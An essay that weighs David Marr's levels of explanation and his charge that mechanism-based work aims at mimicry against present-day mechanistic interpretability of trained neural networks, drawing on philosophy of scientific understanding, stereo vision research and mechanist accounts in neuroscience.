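# Does explaining a learned system by its mechanisms give understanding or only mimicry?

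## Levels of explanation, trained networks and what counts as understanding

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers. Programmers decide how the program combines the numbers, but a learning procedure finds their values by working through examples and correcting errors. The programs that now write text, translate and recognise faces work this way. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes them as "grown" rather than coded by hand. Explaining how these programs work has become a research field of its own. Its researchers have inherited an argument from the study of the brain about whether an explanation should begin with a system's parts or with the problem the system solves.

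The argument matters more because a trained network's parts are visible. A neuroscientist can record from only a small share of the cells in a brain, but anyone who has a trained network on a computer can print out every number in it, feed in a sentence and read off the result of each multiplication. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, naturally infers that it should be possible to reverse-engineer such a program, though doing so is very hard because a modern system has millions of units and trillions of connections that follow no plan a reader can see.

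The people who build these systems are in the same position. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers need only design the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could see inside the networks.

So full access to the parts leaves something out, though it isn't clear what. The list of parts may just be too long, in which case a patient reader with good tools would eventually understand the system. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who moved to MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in the 1970s, thought the problem was of a different kind. His charge that mechanism-based work aims at mimicry rests on a distinction between levels of explanation that is now standard in cognitive science.

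### The Fourier transform at three levels

Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system has to answer different questions at different levels. The computational level, at the top, covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated the scheme with the Fourier transform, which people understand thoroughly at every level.

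The transform takes a signal, such as a sound recording, and works out which frequencies it contains. Let the recording consist of N measurements, x₀ to x_{N−1}. The transform produces N new numbers by the rule

X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πi·kn/N), with the sum running over n from 0 to N−1.

Each X_k measures how much the signal resembles a wave that completes k cycles over the length of the recording. This is what the transform computes, and why it is computed depends on the use. For example, a mains hum at 50 cycles per second affects every original measurement but only a few of the X_k. An engineer can set those few to zero and run the transform backwards to get the recording without the hum. This account of what is computed and why doesn't depend on any particular machine, or on there being a machine at all.

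The rule also leaves open how to do the sums. Following it literally takes N multiplications for each of N outputs, which for 1,024 measurements comes to about a million. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, gets the same answer with far less work. It separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half by itself, giving E_k and O_k. It then recombines them:

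X_k = E_k + w^k·O_k and X_{k+N/2} = E_k − w^k·O_k, where w = e^(−2πi/N).

The saving comes from computing the product w^k·O_k once, since it is used in two outputs. The procedure handles each half the same way, then each quarter, until only single measurements remain. For 1,024 measurements, this reduces the number of multiplications to roughly 5,000.

At the implementation level, a chip can compute the transform. Voltages stand for binary digits, groups of transistors form adders and multipliers, and a memory holds the intermediate results. Marr pointed out that a laser and photographic plates can produce the same transform optically. This method works all at once, without splitting the input into odds and evens, so the algorithm differs as well as the hardware.

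The levels therefore constrain each other only loosely. In Marr's scheme the problem determines the computation, the available hardware largely determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. Progress at one level can add nothing at another. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that a still faster algorithm by Shmuel Winograd revealed nothing new about the nature of Fourier analysis. The loose constraints also limit what can be learned from the lower levels. Someone who recorded every voltage on the chip, but had never heard of frequencies, would find a lot of splitting, multiplying and recombining. They might work out the procedure exactly and still not know what it was for.

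(Marr at first counted four levels. The 1976 paper, like Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, separates mechanisms such as adders and memories from the transistors or neurons that make them up. He later merged the two, and the version with three levels is the one that stuck.)

### What training produces

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, sometimes called a neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a set rule to the total. A common rule is to output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the unit outputs 2. With the same inputs and weights 1 and −1, the total is −1, so it outputs 0. This output is the unit's activation, and it becomes an input to units in the next layer. The activations depend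 on the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

A network's weights are set by training, for which developers choose an objective, a function that scores the network's performance. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that the score typically measures agreement with the available data. A language model is usually trained first to predict the next word or fragment of a word. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, the penalty is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits for one in a hundred. The training algorithm works out which small change to each weight would reduce the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers hope that the network will generalise, meaning that it will also do well on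 data outside the training set. If it does much worse there, it has overfitted, meaning that it has learned quirks of its training examples.

Nothing in the training procedure rewards tidiness, and nobody writes an algorithm at any stage. A programmer who builds a Fourier transform starts from the theory, picks an algorithm and then runs it on a chip. The developers of a trained network write down an objective and can read off the weights, but they have no description of the algorithm, which is Marr's middle level.

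Marr's comment on chess suggests that a network's training objective does not provide even the top level of explanation. He wrote that "Take the opponent's king" states the goal of the game but hardly characterises the problem of achieving it. "Predict the next word" seems to be a similar statement. It specifies how a network is scored, but not which regularities in language allow it to score well.

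Mechanistic interpretability starts from a network's low-level parts and tries to explain its behaviour through its internal representations and computations. Researchers first hoped to match units with concepts one to one, so that a certain unit would be active whenever the input involved cats. *The Story So Far* reports that they soon learned no such mapping existed. This is generally right, but *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that some individual units in image-recognition networks do respond specifically to one thing.

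The primer traces the field's present vocabulary to *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper from a team at OpenAI under Chris Olah, which put forward its central claims as speculation. It proposed that the basic parts of a network are features, and that features correspond to directions. A direction is a fixed combination of many units' activations, for instance "the first unit's activation, minus the second's, plus half the ninth's". When this value is high, the feature is present. Fortune (2025) gives as examples all the conjugations of a particular verb, or any term that suggests "more than". *Zoom In* also proposed that weights join features into circuits, groups of features that together produce some piece of behaviour, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

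A network doesn't necessarily use a direction just because activity along it rises whenever a sentence has a plural subject. To test whether it does, researchers change or remove the activity along that direction and see whether the choice of verb changes. Removing it is called ablation, or lesioning, after the practice in brain research. Unlike brain researchers, people who study networks can undo any lesion and repeat it on a million sentences.

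### What it could mean to understand one

Suppose a team presents a circuit and says it now understands how the network picks its verbs. Whether the team is right depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers of science have given several answers.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if an intervention had changed its causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. Lawrence and colleagues summarise a related account by Finnur Dellsén, in which a scientist understands something by grasping a model of what depends on what. Such a model can be more or less accurate and more or less comprehensive, and improving one can reduce the other. Researchers who study networks constantly face this trade-off, since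 they can describe a few dozen units exactly or all of them roughly.

The what-if account is awkward to apply to a trained network, because anyone with the network on a computer can answer any what-if question about it by making the change and running it, without knowing how it works. If answering these questions were enough for understanding, there would be no puzzle about how to understand the network, which can't be right.

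Henk de Regt's account rules out this argument. In a paper with Dennis Dieks and later in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he argued that scientific understanding depends on theories that are intelligible to the people who use them. His criterion, as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. An engineer who knows Fourier theory can say at once, without running a computer, that playing a recording at half speed halves every frequency in it, or that a shorter click spreads over a wider range of frequencies.

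Intelligibility in this sense varies with people's skills, and de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that it can change over time. A circuit diagram that baffles a newcomer may be clear to someone who has read fifty. Beyond intelligibility, de Regt requires only that an explanation be consistent and fit the evidence, and he treats even these as values that scientists may weigh differently. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a just-so story could meet all these requirements. The worry applies to neural networks, where it is easy to look at ten sentences that activate a unit and invent a satisfying story about what the unit is for.

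A third family of accounts starts from compression. In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who prepared for an exam by memorising a whole proof about a system of logic. Had he forgotten one line in the middle, he would have been lost. A practised logician remembers the rules of the system and the general shape of the argument, and rebuilds the rest when she needs it. Wilkenfeld takes understanding to be this ability, so one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more information about it, of a kind useful in the context, from a shorter and accurate description. On his account, someone who only knows which button to push to get a program's prediction doesn't understand much, because she doesn't possess the compressed description herself.

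Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give the idea a mathematical form and then argue that compression isn't enough. Write L(D) for the number of bits it takes to store some data as they stand, L(M) for the bits it takes to state a model, and L(D|M) for the bits needed to fill in whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

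Their example is an hourly record of rain or no rain, which takes 24 bits a day. If one cold front arrives every day and brings exactly six hours of rain, it is enough to record the hour the rain begins, which takes 5 bits. If stating the rule takes 200 bits, the saving of 19 bits a day exceeds that after eleven days. A rule with many exceptions might never save as many bits as it takes to state.

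But data can be compressed without being understood. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have made Brahe's catalogue much shorter by abbreviating its recurring terms, but would have learned nothing about planets by doing so. A zip program shortens files in a similar way. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always exploits some structure, but that the structure may be in the notation rather than in the thing described. They call compression the "shadow" of understanding, and think understanding itself consists in having a mental model of how the parts of a domain fit together.

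Brevity can also be self-defeating. Logicians have known since 1913 that a single connective, "not both" (written ↑), can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and ordinary reasoning becomes very laborious.

Queloz and Beckmann also suggest a reason trained networks are so hard to interpret. People need to teach and to show others that they know what they are doing, which pushes human knowledge towards a few principles that fit into a conversation. Networks face no such pressure, because they are trained only to predict well. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect networks to develop what they call opaque understanding, which has high predictive power but is too complicated to communicate.

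That phrase credits the network with understanding, but Wilkenfeld's definition, which is framed for persons, does not. Marr's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns what people understand about a system. Whether people understand a system is a separate question from whether the system itself understands anything. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, but few would say that it understands arithmetic. Conversely, a language model might have an excellent grasp of French grammar, by any standard, without anyone knowing how.

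### Four tests

None of these accounts is enough on its own to judge whether an explanation of a network is good, but together they suggest four things to check.

1. Does the explanation predict what the network will do with new inputs, including the mistakes it will make?
2. Does it predict what will happen when someone removes or changes an internal part?
3. Is it shorter than the network, once the exceptions count towards its length?
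4. Does it say why the network is built this way, that is, why this method suits this problem?

An exact copy of the network would pass the first two checks, predicting outputs and predicting the effects of interventions, simply by being run. So the predictions should come from the explanation, before anyone runs the network. Predicting interventions is the stricter check and the better guard against plausible but false explanations, because an explanation can get the outputs right and still be wrong about the network's internals. The requirement of brevity rules out the copy. As for the last question, Kepler could predict the position of Venus from three short laws but couldn't explain why planets move that way, as Newton later did.

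A made-up case shows how much results on the four tests can differ. Suppose someone trains a network with a single layer of weights and no nonlinear step to output the Fourier transform of 1,024 measurements. Given enough examples, training will settle on values between −1 and 1 for about two million weights (each output has a real and an imaginary part). A patient reader of a printout might notice that each row of weights rises and falls like a wave, with one more cycle from each frequency to the next, and could then replace the whole table with a one-line trigonometric formula. She could predict that a steady tone will produce one strong peak (and its mirror image), and that deleting the weights behind one output will remove only that frequency. She would have passed three of the four tests by working up from the weights.

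The physics of sound and vibration explains why the shapes are waves. Many physical systems pass a steady wave along with its frequency unchanged, and they do this for no other shape. That fact is not in any of the table's weights, but a reader who already knew it would have recognised the table immediately.

The case is also far easier to explain than real ones, because it has a single layer and there is a one-line formula for its weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that a network trained on data as rich as images or language may have no description much shorter than itself.

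## Marr's charge that mechanism-based work aims at mimicry

Marr himself began by trying to explain the brain by its mechanisms. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, in which he interpreted its very regular wiring as a memory for learned movements. He calculated that each of its 15 million Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry its output, could learn more than 200 input patterns. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) recalled finding the theory disappointing even if it was correct. Someone who wanted to program a mechanical arm could learn from it that the arm would need a large, simple memory, but not why it would need one or what to put in it.

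He saw the same gap in the recordings from single neurons that were exciting his colleagues. Physiologists had found cells that responded to the sight of a hand. Even if they went on to find the proverbial grandmother cell, which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, they would not know how to build one from the outputs of other cells, or why a brain should have one. Marr thought that anyone who knew these things should be able to write a program that did the cell's job, and finding the hand cells hadn't enabled anyone to do that. So in 1973 he moved to MIT, where people were trying to make machines see.

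### The argument step by step

Marr made the mimicry charge in the last pages of his 1977 paper. He repeated much of it word for word in *In Defense of the Approach*, the final chapter of his book *Vision*, which he wrote as a conversation with an imaginary sceptic. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The aim of studying information processing is to formulate particular problems and understand how to solve them.
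2. So the structure of those problems is central, and the mechanisms that carry out the solutions are not.
3. Researchers should therefore find a problem they can solve well, solve it, and then examine human performance in the light of the solution.
4. Someone who studies a mechanism instead of a problem can get no Type 1 result, which is Marr's name for a compact theory of a problem that stands apart from any procedure for solving it.

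Marr prized Type 1 results because they last. Once the theory of a problem is established, nobody has to work it out again, just as nobody has to prove a theorem again. His simplest example is a cash register. A register adds prices, and the theory also has to explain why it adds rather than, say, multiplies. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Only addition satisfies all these rules. If the register multiplied, one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. The explanation holds for any register, whatever its parts.

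With the third step, Marr also advised on which problems to choose. He recommended things people do fluently and without thinking, such as seeing, because it is hard to imagine how anyone could do them so reliably without a sound method. He advised against chess, mental arithmetic and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where the solver must work out which digit each letter stands for. People are not very good at these, so their performance is a poor guide to the structure of the problem.

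Marr's charge became harsher between the two versions. In 1977 he warned that such studies can easily degenerate into programs that mimic some small part of human performance. In the book he added that mimicry is their goal. The earlier warning is easier to defend, since few of the people he criticised would have agreed that mimicry was their goal.

### Feathers and stereo vision

Marr's best-known illustration is flight. In *In Defense of the Approach* he says it is obvious that nobody can understand how a bird flies by speculating about the fine structure of a feather. The natural next step was to copy the bird, but flapping imitation wings didn't work either. He calls this the mimicry phase. The advance came with aerodynamics, which explains how air moving past a wing of the right shape produces lift. It puts a bird in the same class as a Boeing 747 and a gnat in another, because a gnat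 stays up by "treading air" in turbulence. Someone who classified flyers by what their parts visibly do would probably group the bird with the gnat, since both flap.

This oversimplifies the history. Otto Lilienthal measured the lift of curved surfaces in the nineteenth century after a long study of birds' wings, and the Wright brothers used his tables to design their first gliders. Studying wings closely helped produce the aerodynamics. Marr's claim is that we can't understand flight by studying *only* feathers, which leaves open that studying them can help.

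His evidence from stereo vision is more detailed. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two eyes, and this shift, called the disparity, depends on the object's distance. To measure the disparity, the brain must first match each spot in the left image with its counterpart in the right. If each eye sees a row of four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairings, of which only four are correct. Béla Julesz had shown, using pairs of computer-generated random-dot images, that people can match the two images even without recognisable objects to guide them.

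Marr (1982), in *Vision*, describes how he and Tomaso Poggio asked what about the physical world makes one pairing right. A mark on a surface can only be in one place at a time, so a dot in one image should almost always pair with at most one dot in the other. They called this rule uniqueness. Surfaces are mostly smooth, so the disparity should change gradually almost everywhere, a rule they called continuity. Marr then argued that these rules, together with the obvious one that black dots pair only with black dots, are enough to determine the answer. Suppose a fraction v of the positions in each image are black. At the true disparity, every black dot lines up with its partner, so a fraction v of the positions match. At a wrong disparity, black dots line up only by coincidence, at a fraction of about v² of the positions. With v = 0.05, a patch of 1,000 positions has 50 matches at the true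 disparity and two or three at a wrong one.

They turned the rules into a network with one unit for every possible pairing. A unit starts at 1 if the two positions both hold black dots and at 0 otherwise, and then all the units update themselves repeatedly:

c_{t+1} = σ( Σ_S c_t − ε·Σ_O c_t + c₀ )

Here c_t is a unit's value after t rounds and c₀ is its starting value. The first sum is over S, the unit's neighbours at the same disparity, which support it because of continuity. The second is over O, the rival pairings along the same two lines of sight, which count against it because of uniqueness. The rivals are weighted by ε, and σ gives 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. In one of Marr's examples, the false pairings disappeared within 14 rounds.

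Other groups published similar networks without first analysing the problem, and Marr went through their mistakes. Dev's 1975 network had the supporting connections right, but its rivals lay along a line straight out from the viewer, midway between the two lines of sight. This amounts to assuming that a viewer can see only one surface in any direction, but someone looking into a shallow lake can see both the surface of the water and the bottom. The correct rule is that each visible mark lies on only one of them. Sugie and Suwa made the same mistake, while Hirai and Fukushima got uniqueness right but left out continuity. In a wiring diagram, Dev's mistake is one line of rivals where there should be two at a different angle, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found it without thinking about surfaces.

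But the case is not as clean as Marr's summary of it. He wrote that none of the other models computed the right thing, and then described one that nearly did. Julesz had imagined two sheets of compass needles joined by springs. A needle can point in only one direction, which gives uniqueness, and the springs make neighbouring needles agree, which gives continuity. Marr admitted that this model came closest to his requirements, although Julesz had not stated them. (It was unclear how it would work on anything but random dots.)

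Marr and Poggio's own network also didn't match human vision, even though the theory behind it was correct. It didn't need eye movements, which seem to be important for human stereo vision. It also couldn't easily explain why people can still fuse two images when one is badly out of focus, or why some people can when one is 15% larger than the other. By 1979 they had replaced it with a different algorithm. They kept the same theory of the problem, but they couldn't determine from it which algorithm the brain uses, so they needed experiments on human viewers.

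### Programs that resembled people

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, kept up a conversation largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum came to regard it as mere mimicry, and Marr agreed. Marr knew that his other targets were more controversial.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had modelled human problem-solving with production systems, sets of rules of the form "if the memory contains this, do that". The rules pass information through a shared store, which looks a bit like human short-term memory. Marr thought such resemblances were side effects unrelated to what is really going on, and compared them with the use of Fourier analysis in vision research. If you split an image into coarse and fine waves, simple operations on the waves reproduce some visual illusions, the detection of repeated patterns and the separation of an object's overall shape from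 its detail. Yet people who wrote programs to analyse images ignored the method because it was virtually useless for the main job of vision, working out what is there. So a model can match many facts about human performance and still be the wrong model.

This is a good point, but Marr mixed it with a weaker one. He found production systems badly designed and hard to use, and couldn't believe that the brain would be so poorly designed at such a basic level. But evolution often produces awkward designs, and elsewhere in the same paper Marr describes evolution as adding one new module after another.

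Marr objected that Donald Norman and David Rumelhart described long-term memory as a network of linked items without saying what the links were for. They could report that two ideas seemed associated, but Marr wanted them to identify a problem people can solve, show that solving it requires a memory organised in a certain way, and then derive the associations as by-products.

Marr had a similar complaint about Marvin Minsky's frames, which are bundles of labelled slots. A frame for an elephant might give its name as Clyde, its colour as pink and its appetite as large. *In Defense of the Approach* objects that nobody had worked out what frames can and can't represent, so a frame was just a convenient place for a programmer to store things. Marr called this thinking in similes, because it likens memory to a table with slots without explaining what memory has to do.

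### Barlow's dogma

Marr's complaint about neuroscientists was different, since they were studying the real mechanism rather than inventing one. His target was Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who in 1972 summed up his view of the brain in five "dogmas". The first, as Marr quotes it, is that we understand the nervous system well enough once we can describe how each nerve cell influences and responds to other cells. Marr accepted part of this, because the brain has no separate observer of the cells' activity. But he thought it left out the computational level. Thinking about neurons alone won't reveal uniqueness and continuity, because these are facts about surfaces.

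Marr also thought that people often described neurons loosely. They called some cells in the eye blob detectors because the cells respond strongly to a small blob, but the same cells also respond to a line, an edge or a pair of blobs. In his view, the cells apply a mathematical filter to the image, and detecting an edge from the filter's output takes further processing. People had failed to notice that this processing needed explaining because they thought of the cells as both filters and detectors.

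Marr was a little unfair to Barlow. Barlow's second dogma, in *Single Units and Sensation*, is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest active neurons. This is a very general claim about what the system is for. Even Barlow's work on the frog's eye was aimed at a problem from the start. Husbands, in *An Interview with Horace Barlow*, records that students of animal behaviour had suggested that quite primitive mechanisms early in the senses could explain an animal's simpler reactions, and it occurred to Barlow that cells in the frog's retina might be suited to making it snap at small moving things.

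In the same 2006 interview, Barlow said that the dogmas had stood up "reasonably well". But he thought he had clung too long to a related idea, that the senses work to remove redundant information. Recordings from awake monkeys had made this idea hard to maintain, because neurons in one visual area fired much more often than seemed consistent with it. Here evidence about the mechanism helped to correct a mistaken view of its purpose.

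Eliasmith and Kolbeck (2015), in *Marr's Attacks*, also find two targets in his work, which they call reductionism and vagueness. Marr tended to treat his complaints as one. When the sceptic in his dialogue asks whether mimicry is just the business of thinking in similes, Marr answers that it very much is. But answering each complaint would take different evidence. Newell and Simon could have answered the mimicry charge by showing that people really solve problems with production rules. Barlow was already recording from real cells, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't have told him why the cells respond as they do.

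### From imitation to dissection

Marr aimed his mimicry charge at people who build networks. His stereo examples were all networks that someone had proposed, not circuits that someone had traced in a brain. Developers who train a language model on human writing arguably build an imitation of human performance, but mechanistic interpretability researchers take the finished network apart. Applying the charge to their work requires the further premise that an accurate account of how a system works is just another copy of the system if it doesn't state the problem the system solves.

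This premise has some merit. Researchers sometimes train a replacement model, a simpler, more readable model that stands in for parts of a network. A replacement that goes through the same steps as the original is a better copy than one that only gives the same answers, but a reader could follow every step and still not know why the steps work. *In Defense of the Approach* makes a similar point about machine code for the fast Fourier transform. The instructions don't help a reader understand the transform until someone adds comments, and then it is the comments that describe what the code is doing. A researcher who labels a feature "plural subject" is adding a comment to the network. On Marr's view, good comments depend on a theory of the problem, and a label that someone chose after looking at a few dozen example sentences may not be based on one.

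I don't think this is enough to make the word "mimicry" fit.

Even so, "mimicry" is the wrong word for a well-tested circuit. Resemblance in behaviour gave no reason to believe in a production system's mechanism, but interventions do give a reason to believe in a circuit. A researcher who correctly predicts that removing a certain direction will make a model choose the wrong verb knows something about its workings that she couldn't have learned by imitating its outputs. She may still be unable to say why the model works this way. Marr made this complaint about neurons, and it applies to trained networks without any extra premise.

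### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

Leaving out the why is a fault only if there is a why to find, and Marr conceded that there might not be. He contrasted Type 1 theories with Type 2 theories, in which many processes act at once and their interaction is its own simplest description, though he thought there was a spectrum between the two. His example was protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape. At each moment only a few of the possible interactions along the chain matter, but they are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, and it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising work in 1977 simulated the chain in detail until it settled. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a trained network, has since predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them, but it didn't supply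 a compact theory of folding.

Marr was willing to accept Type 2 theories in his own field. Julesz had proposed a neat rule for when people can tell two visual textures apart. The textures must differ either in how often each brightness occurs or in how often pairs of brightnesses occur at a given spacing. But Julesz also found textures that differ in their pairs and still look the same. Marr preferred an untidy collection of processes that group nearby marks together, and he warned that a neat theory that usually predicts correctly may be quite different in nature from the true explanation. He also suggested that English grammar might be of Type 2, a set of wired-in conventions for turning thoughts into a single sequence of words. By the time he wrote the book, he was more hopeful about a separate theory of syntax.

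Until someone finds a Type 1 theory for a problem, nobody can be sure which type the problem is, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Marr worried that a large program could hide the few decisions that mattered among many minor ones. The same could be true of a trained network, whose weights aren't sorted into important and unimportant. He advised working on problems that probably have Type 1 solutions, which is sensible for someone choosing a research topic but doesn't help someone who has to explain a particular network.

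Marr allowed that for Type 2 problems, the details of the mechanism may be the main source of insight, and that researchers can often explore them only by building the mechanism. He judged such work by its performance, since its only virtue might be that it works. Most AI programs of the 1970s failed this test. Today's language models work well enough to pass it, so by Marr's standard they are serious candidates for Type 2 solutions.

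Marr also admired some work that was openly about mechanisms. *In Defense of the Approach* shows that he valued very highly Gunther Stent's study of exactly how a leech swims, as well as housefly research by a group in Tübingen, which considered both the fly's task and the equations for its behavior. Marr reports that the fly steers by about five fast, inflexible systems, and that its turning force responds to what it sees in only 21 milliseconds. One system makes it land when its view expands quickly enough. Another makes it chase small moving objects, with settings that suit another fly a few inches away, so one can predict that it will sometimes chase a distant elephant and miss.

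Marr's reservation was that results like these don't generalise far. We can't learn how people see from knowing how a leech swims. But that limit doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how leeches swim, and it matters about as little to a researcher who wants to know how one particular network selects verbs.

### Must mechanism-first work fail?

Marr's argument starts from the premise that research aims to understand problems. Given that aim, mechanisms are secondary almost by definition. Someone who wants to understand a particular system, perhaps because many people are about to rely on it, can reject that premise, and the rest of the argument is then much weaker.

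The last step is too strong even for those who share Marr's aim. His premises don't rule out reaching a Type 1 theory by studying a mechanism, because the mechanism may reveal what the problem is. Something like this happened to Marr. In October 1973 he heard the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington lecture on patients with damage to the left or right parietal lobe, a region towards the back of the brain. Patients with damage on the right could recognise a bucket from the side, but when they saw it from above they vehemently denied that it could be one. Patients with damage on the left often couldn't name an object or say what it was for, but they could show that they had grasped its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use, and that vision alone can deliver a description of shape. This became central to his account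 of what vision is for. Warrington had studied her patients' behaviour rather than their wiring, but damage to parts of the brain had separated the two abilities.

A researcher who starts from the problem can also go wrong. The sceptic in *In Defense of the Approach* suggests that there might be two theories of the same task, and neurons might only be able to carry out the inferior one. Marr replies that this has probably already happened. Berthold Horn had worked out equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading, but Marr suspected that neurons couldn't easily solve them and that people get by with a "poor man's version" based on cruder assumptions. He still thought Horn's theory was probably indispensable for identifying that version, though it couldn't replace the search for it.

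So the argument shows that mechanism-first work is incomplete, not that it must fail. In calmer passages, Marr calls the computational level a "necessary complement" to the others and accepts that we must eventually explain a system at every level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, also argue that each level contributes something distinct. Marr's real disagreement with mechanism-first researchers is about where to begin, and his own theory of vision, parts of which later researchers challenged, is only one piece of evidence on that question.

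Part of Marr's case for starting at the top was that circuits are too complicated for people to follow. He doubted that anyone would ever finish tying explanations of the brain to its structure, and joked that he could understand the formulas of the fast Fourier transform for only about ten minutes at a time, let alone a circuit diagram. This is a different kind of reason because it depends on the tools available, and Marr had no way to read out every connection in a brain or to undo a lesion.

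## Arguments for starting from mechanisms or from training

Marr accused people who worked on mechanisms of settling for mimicry, and some philosophers of biology have since made almost the same accusation against people who ignore mechanisms. Psychologists who build networks have asked whether a problem-level theory exists for every ability. Some AI researchers would rather start from the training that produces a network than from the problem it solves or its parts.

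### Models that match the real parts

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists explain a process by describing the things that take part in it, what they do, and how their organisation produces the result. For instance, a nerve cell passes on a signal when a change in voltage lets calcium into the end of the cell. The calcium makes small sacs release a chemical, which crosses the gap to the next cell. Anyone who knows these steps can see why the signal stops if there is no calcium.

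In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned this view into a test for models, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement (3M). Cao and Yamins (2021) quote its two conditions in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. A model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes that, by this standard, a model that only relates inputs to outputs is not an explanation, however well it predicts.

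Cao and Yamins give a clear example, in which a research group trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the responses of a detailed simulation of a single large cortical neuron. The network did well on new inputs. But its seven layers don't correspond to seven parts of the cell, and its weights don't represent anything in it. Marr would have objected that nobody had said what the cell was for, while Kaplan and Craver's objection is that the model has the wrong parts.

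Some of Marr's own work also fails the requirement. He and Poggio had a good theory of the stereo problem, but people's brains don't seem to use the first network they built from it, so by the 3M standard that network doesn't explain human vision.

Some mechanists regard Marr's top two levels as a rough sketch of a mechanism, which researchers will later fill in with real parts. Bechtel and Shagrir think this undervalues the computational level. In their view, that level specifies what a mechanism has to do, which depends on things outside the mechanism.

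Their example is a group of cells in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. The cells receive signals about the eye's velocity and send out signals about its position. If v is the velocity, the position at time t is

E(t) = E(0) + ∫ v(s) ds, with the integral running from 0 to t.

An eye that turns at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second ends up 10 degrees from where it started. To turn velocity signals into position signals, the cells therefore have to integrate, or keep a running total of the velocity signals. An anatomist might trace every connection and find that the cells keep this total, but they keep it because of how an eye's position depends on its velocity. Knowing this also helped researchers discover what the cells do. Recordings had shown velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and anyone who knew how the two are related could infer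 that the cells integrate.

Bechtel and Shagrir therefore give both sides a role. Studying the environment establishes what the phenomenon is, and studying the parts explains how the system produces it. They also defend the middle level with a simple circuit from molecular biology in which two components inhibit each other. Over a wide range of settings, this circuit works as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input is much weaker. That holds whatever the components are made of, so a list of the molecules in one cell would leave it out. However, Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about spotting the relevant facts in the environment, which often aren't obvious.

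Cao and Yamins keep the demand for real parts but relax it. No two monkeys have matching sets of neurons, at least in the later stages of vision. If a model had to match a brain cell by cell, one monkey's brain would fail as a model of another's. They propose two conditions. The model must be detailed enough to run, meaning that it can take new inputs of the kind the animal gets and produce the behaviour in question. And researchers should map the model to a brain in the same way that they map one animal's brain to another's. For the higher visual areas, this usually means treating each neuron in one animal as a weighted sum of neurons in the other:

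n_i(x) ≈ Σ a_ij · m_j(x)

Here n_i(x) is the response of neuron i in the first animal to image x, and m_j(x) is the response of neuron j in the second animal. The weights a_ij must stay the same for every image. To test a model, researchers use its units in place of the second animal's neurons.

Some image-recognition networks do well on this test. Researchers trained them to sort photographs into a thousand categories, using no data from brains. Yet activity in their later layers predicts the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, with a correlation of about 0.7. Cao and Yamins cite an unpublished estimate of about 0.8 when the predictions come from a second monkey instead. A model given the correct category of every object predicted the neurons much less well, although it solved the task perfectly.

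Cao and Yamins concede that matching by weighted sums is probably too loose, because mixing a set of edge-detecting cells this way can produce a set with no edge detectors in it.

A deeper difficulty for any mapping requirement is that even a perfect match may explain nothing. A second monkey is an excellent model of the first by these standards, but merely having a second monkey doesn't help anyone understand vision. Cao and Yamins accept that an explanation must also be intelligible, and discuss that condition in a companion paper.

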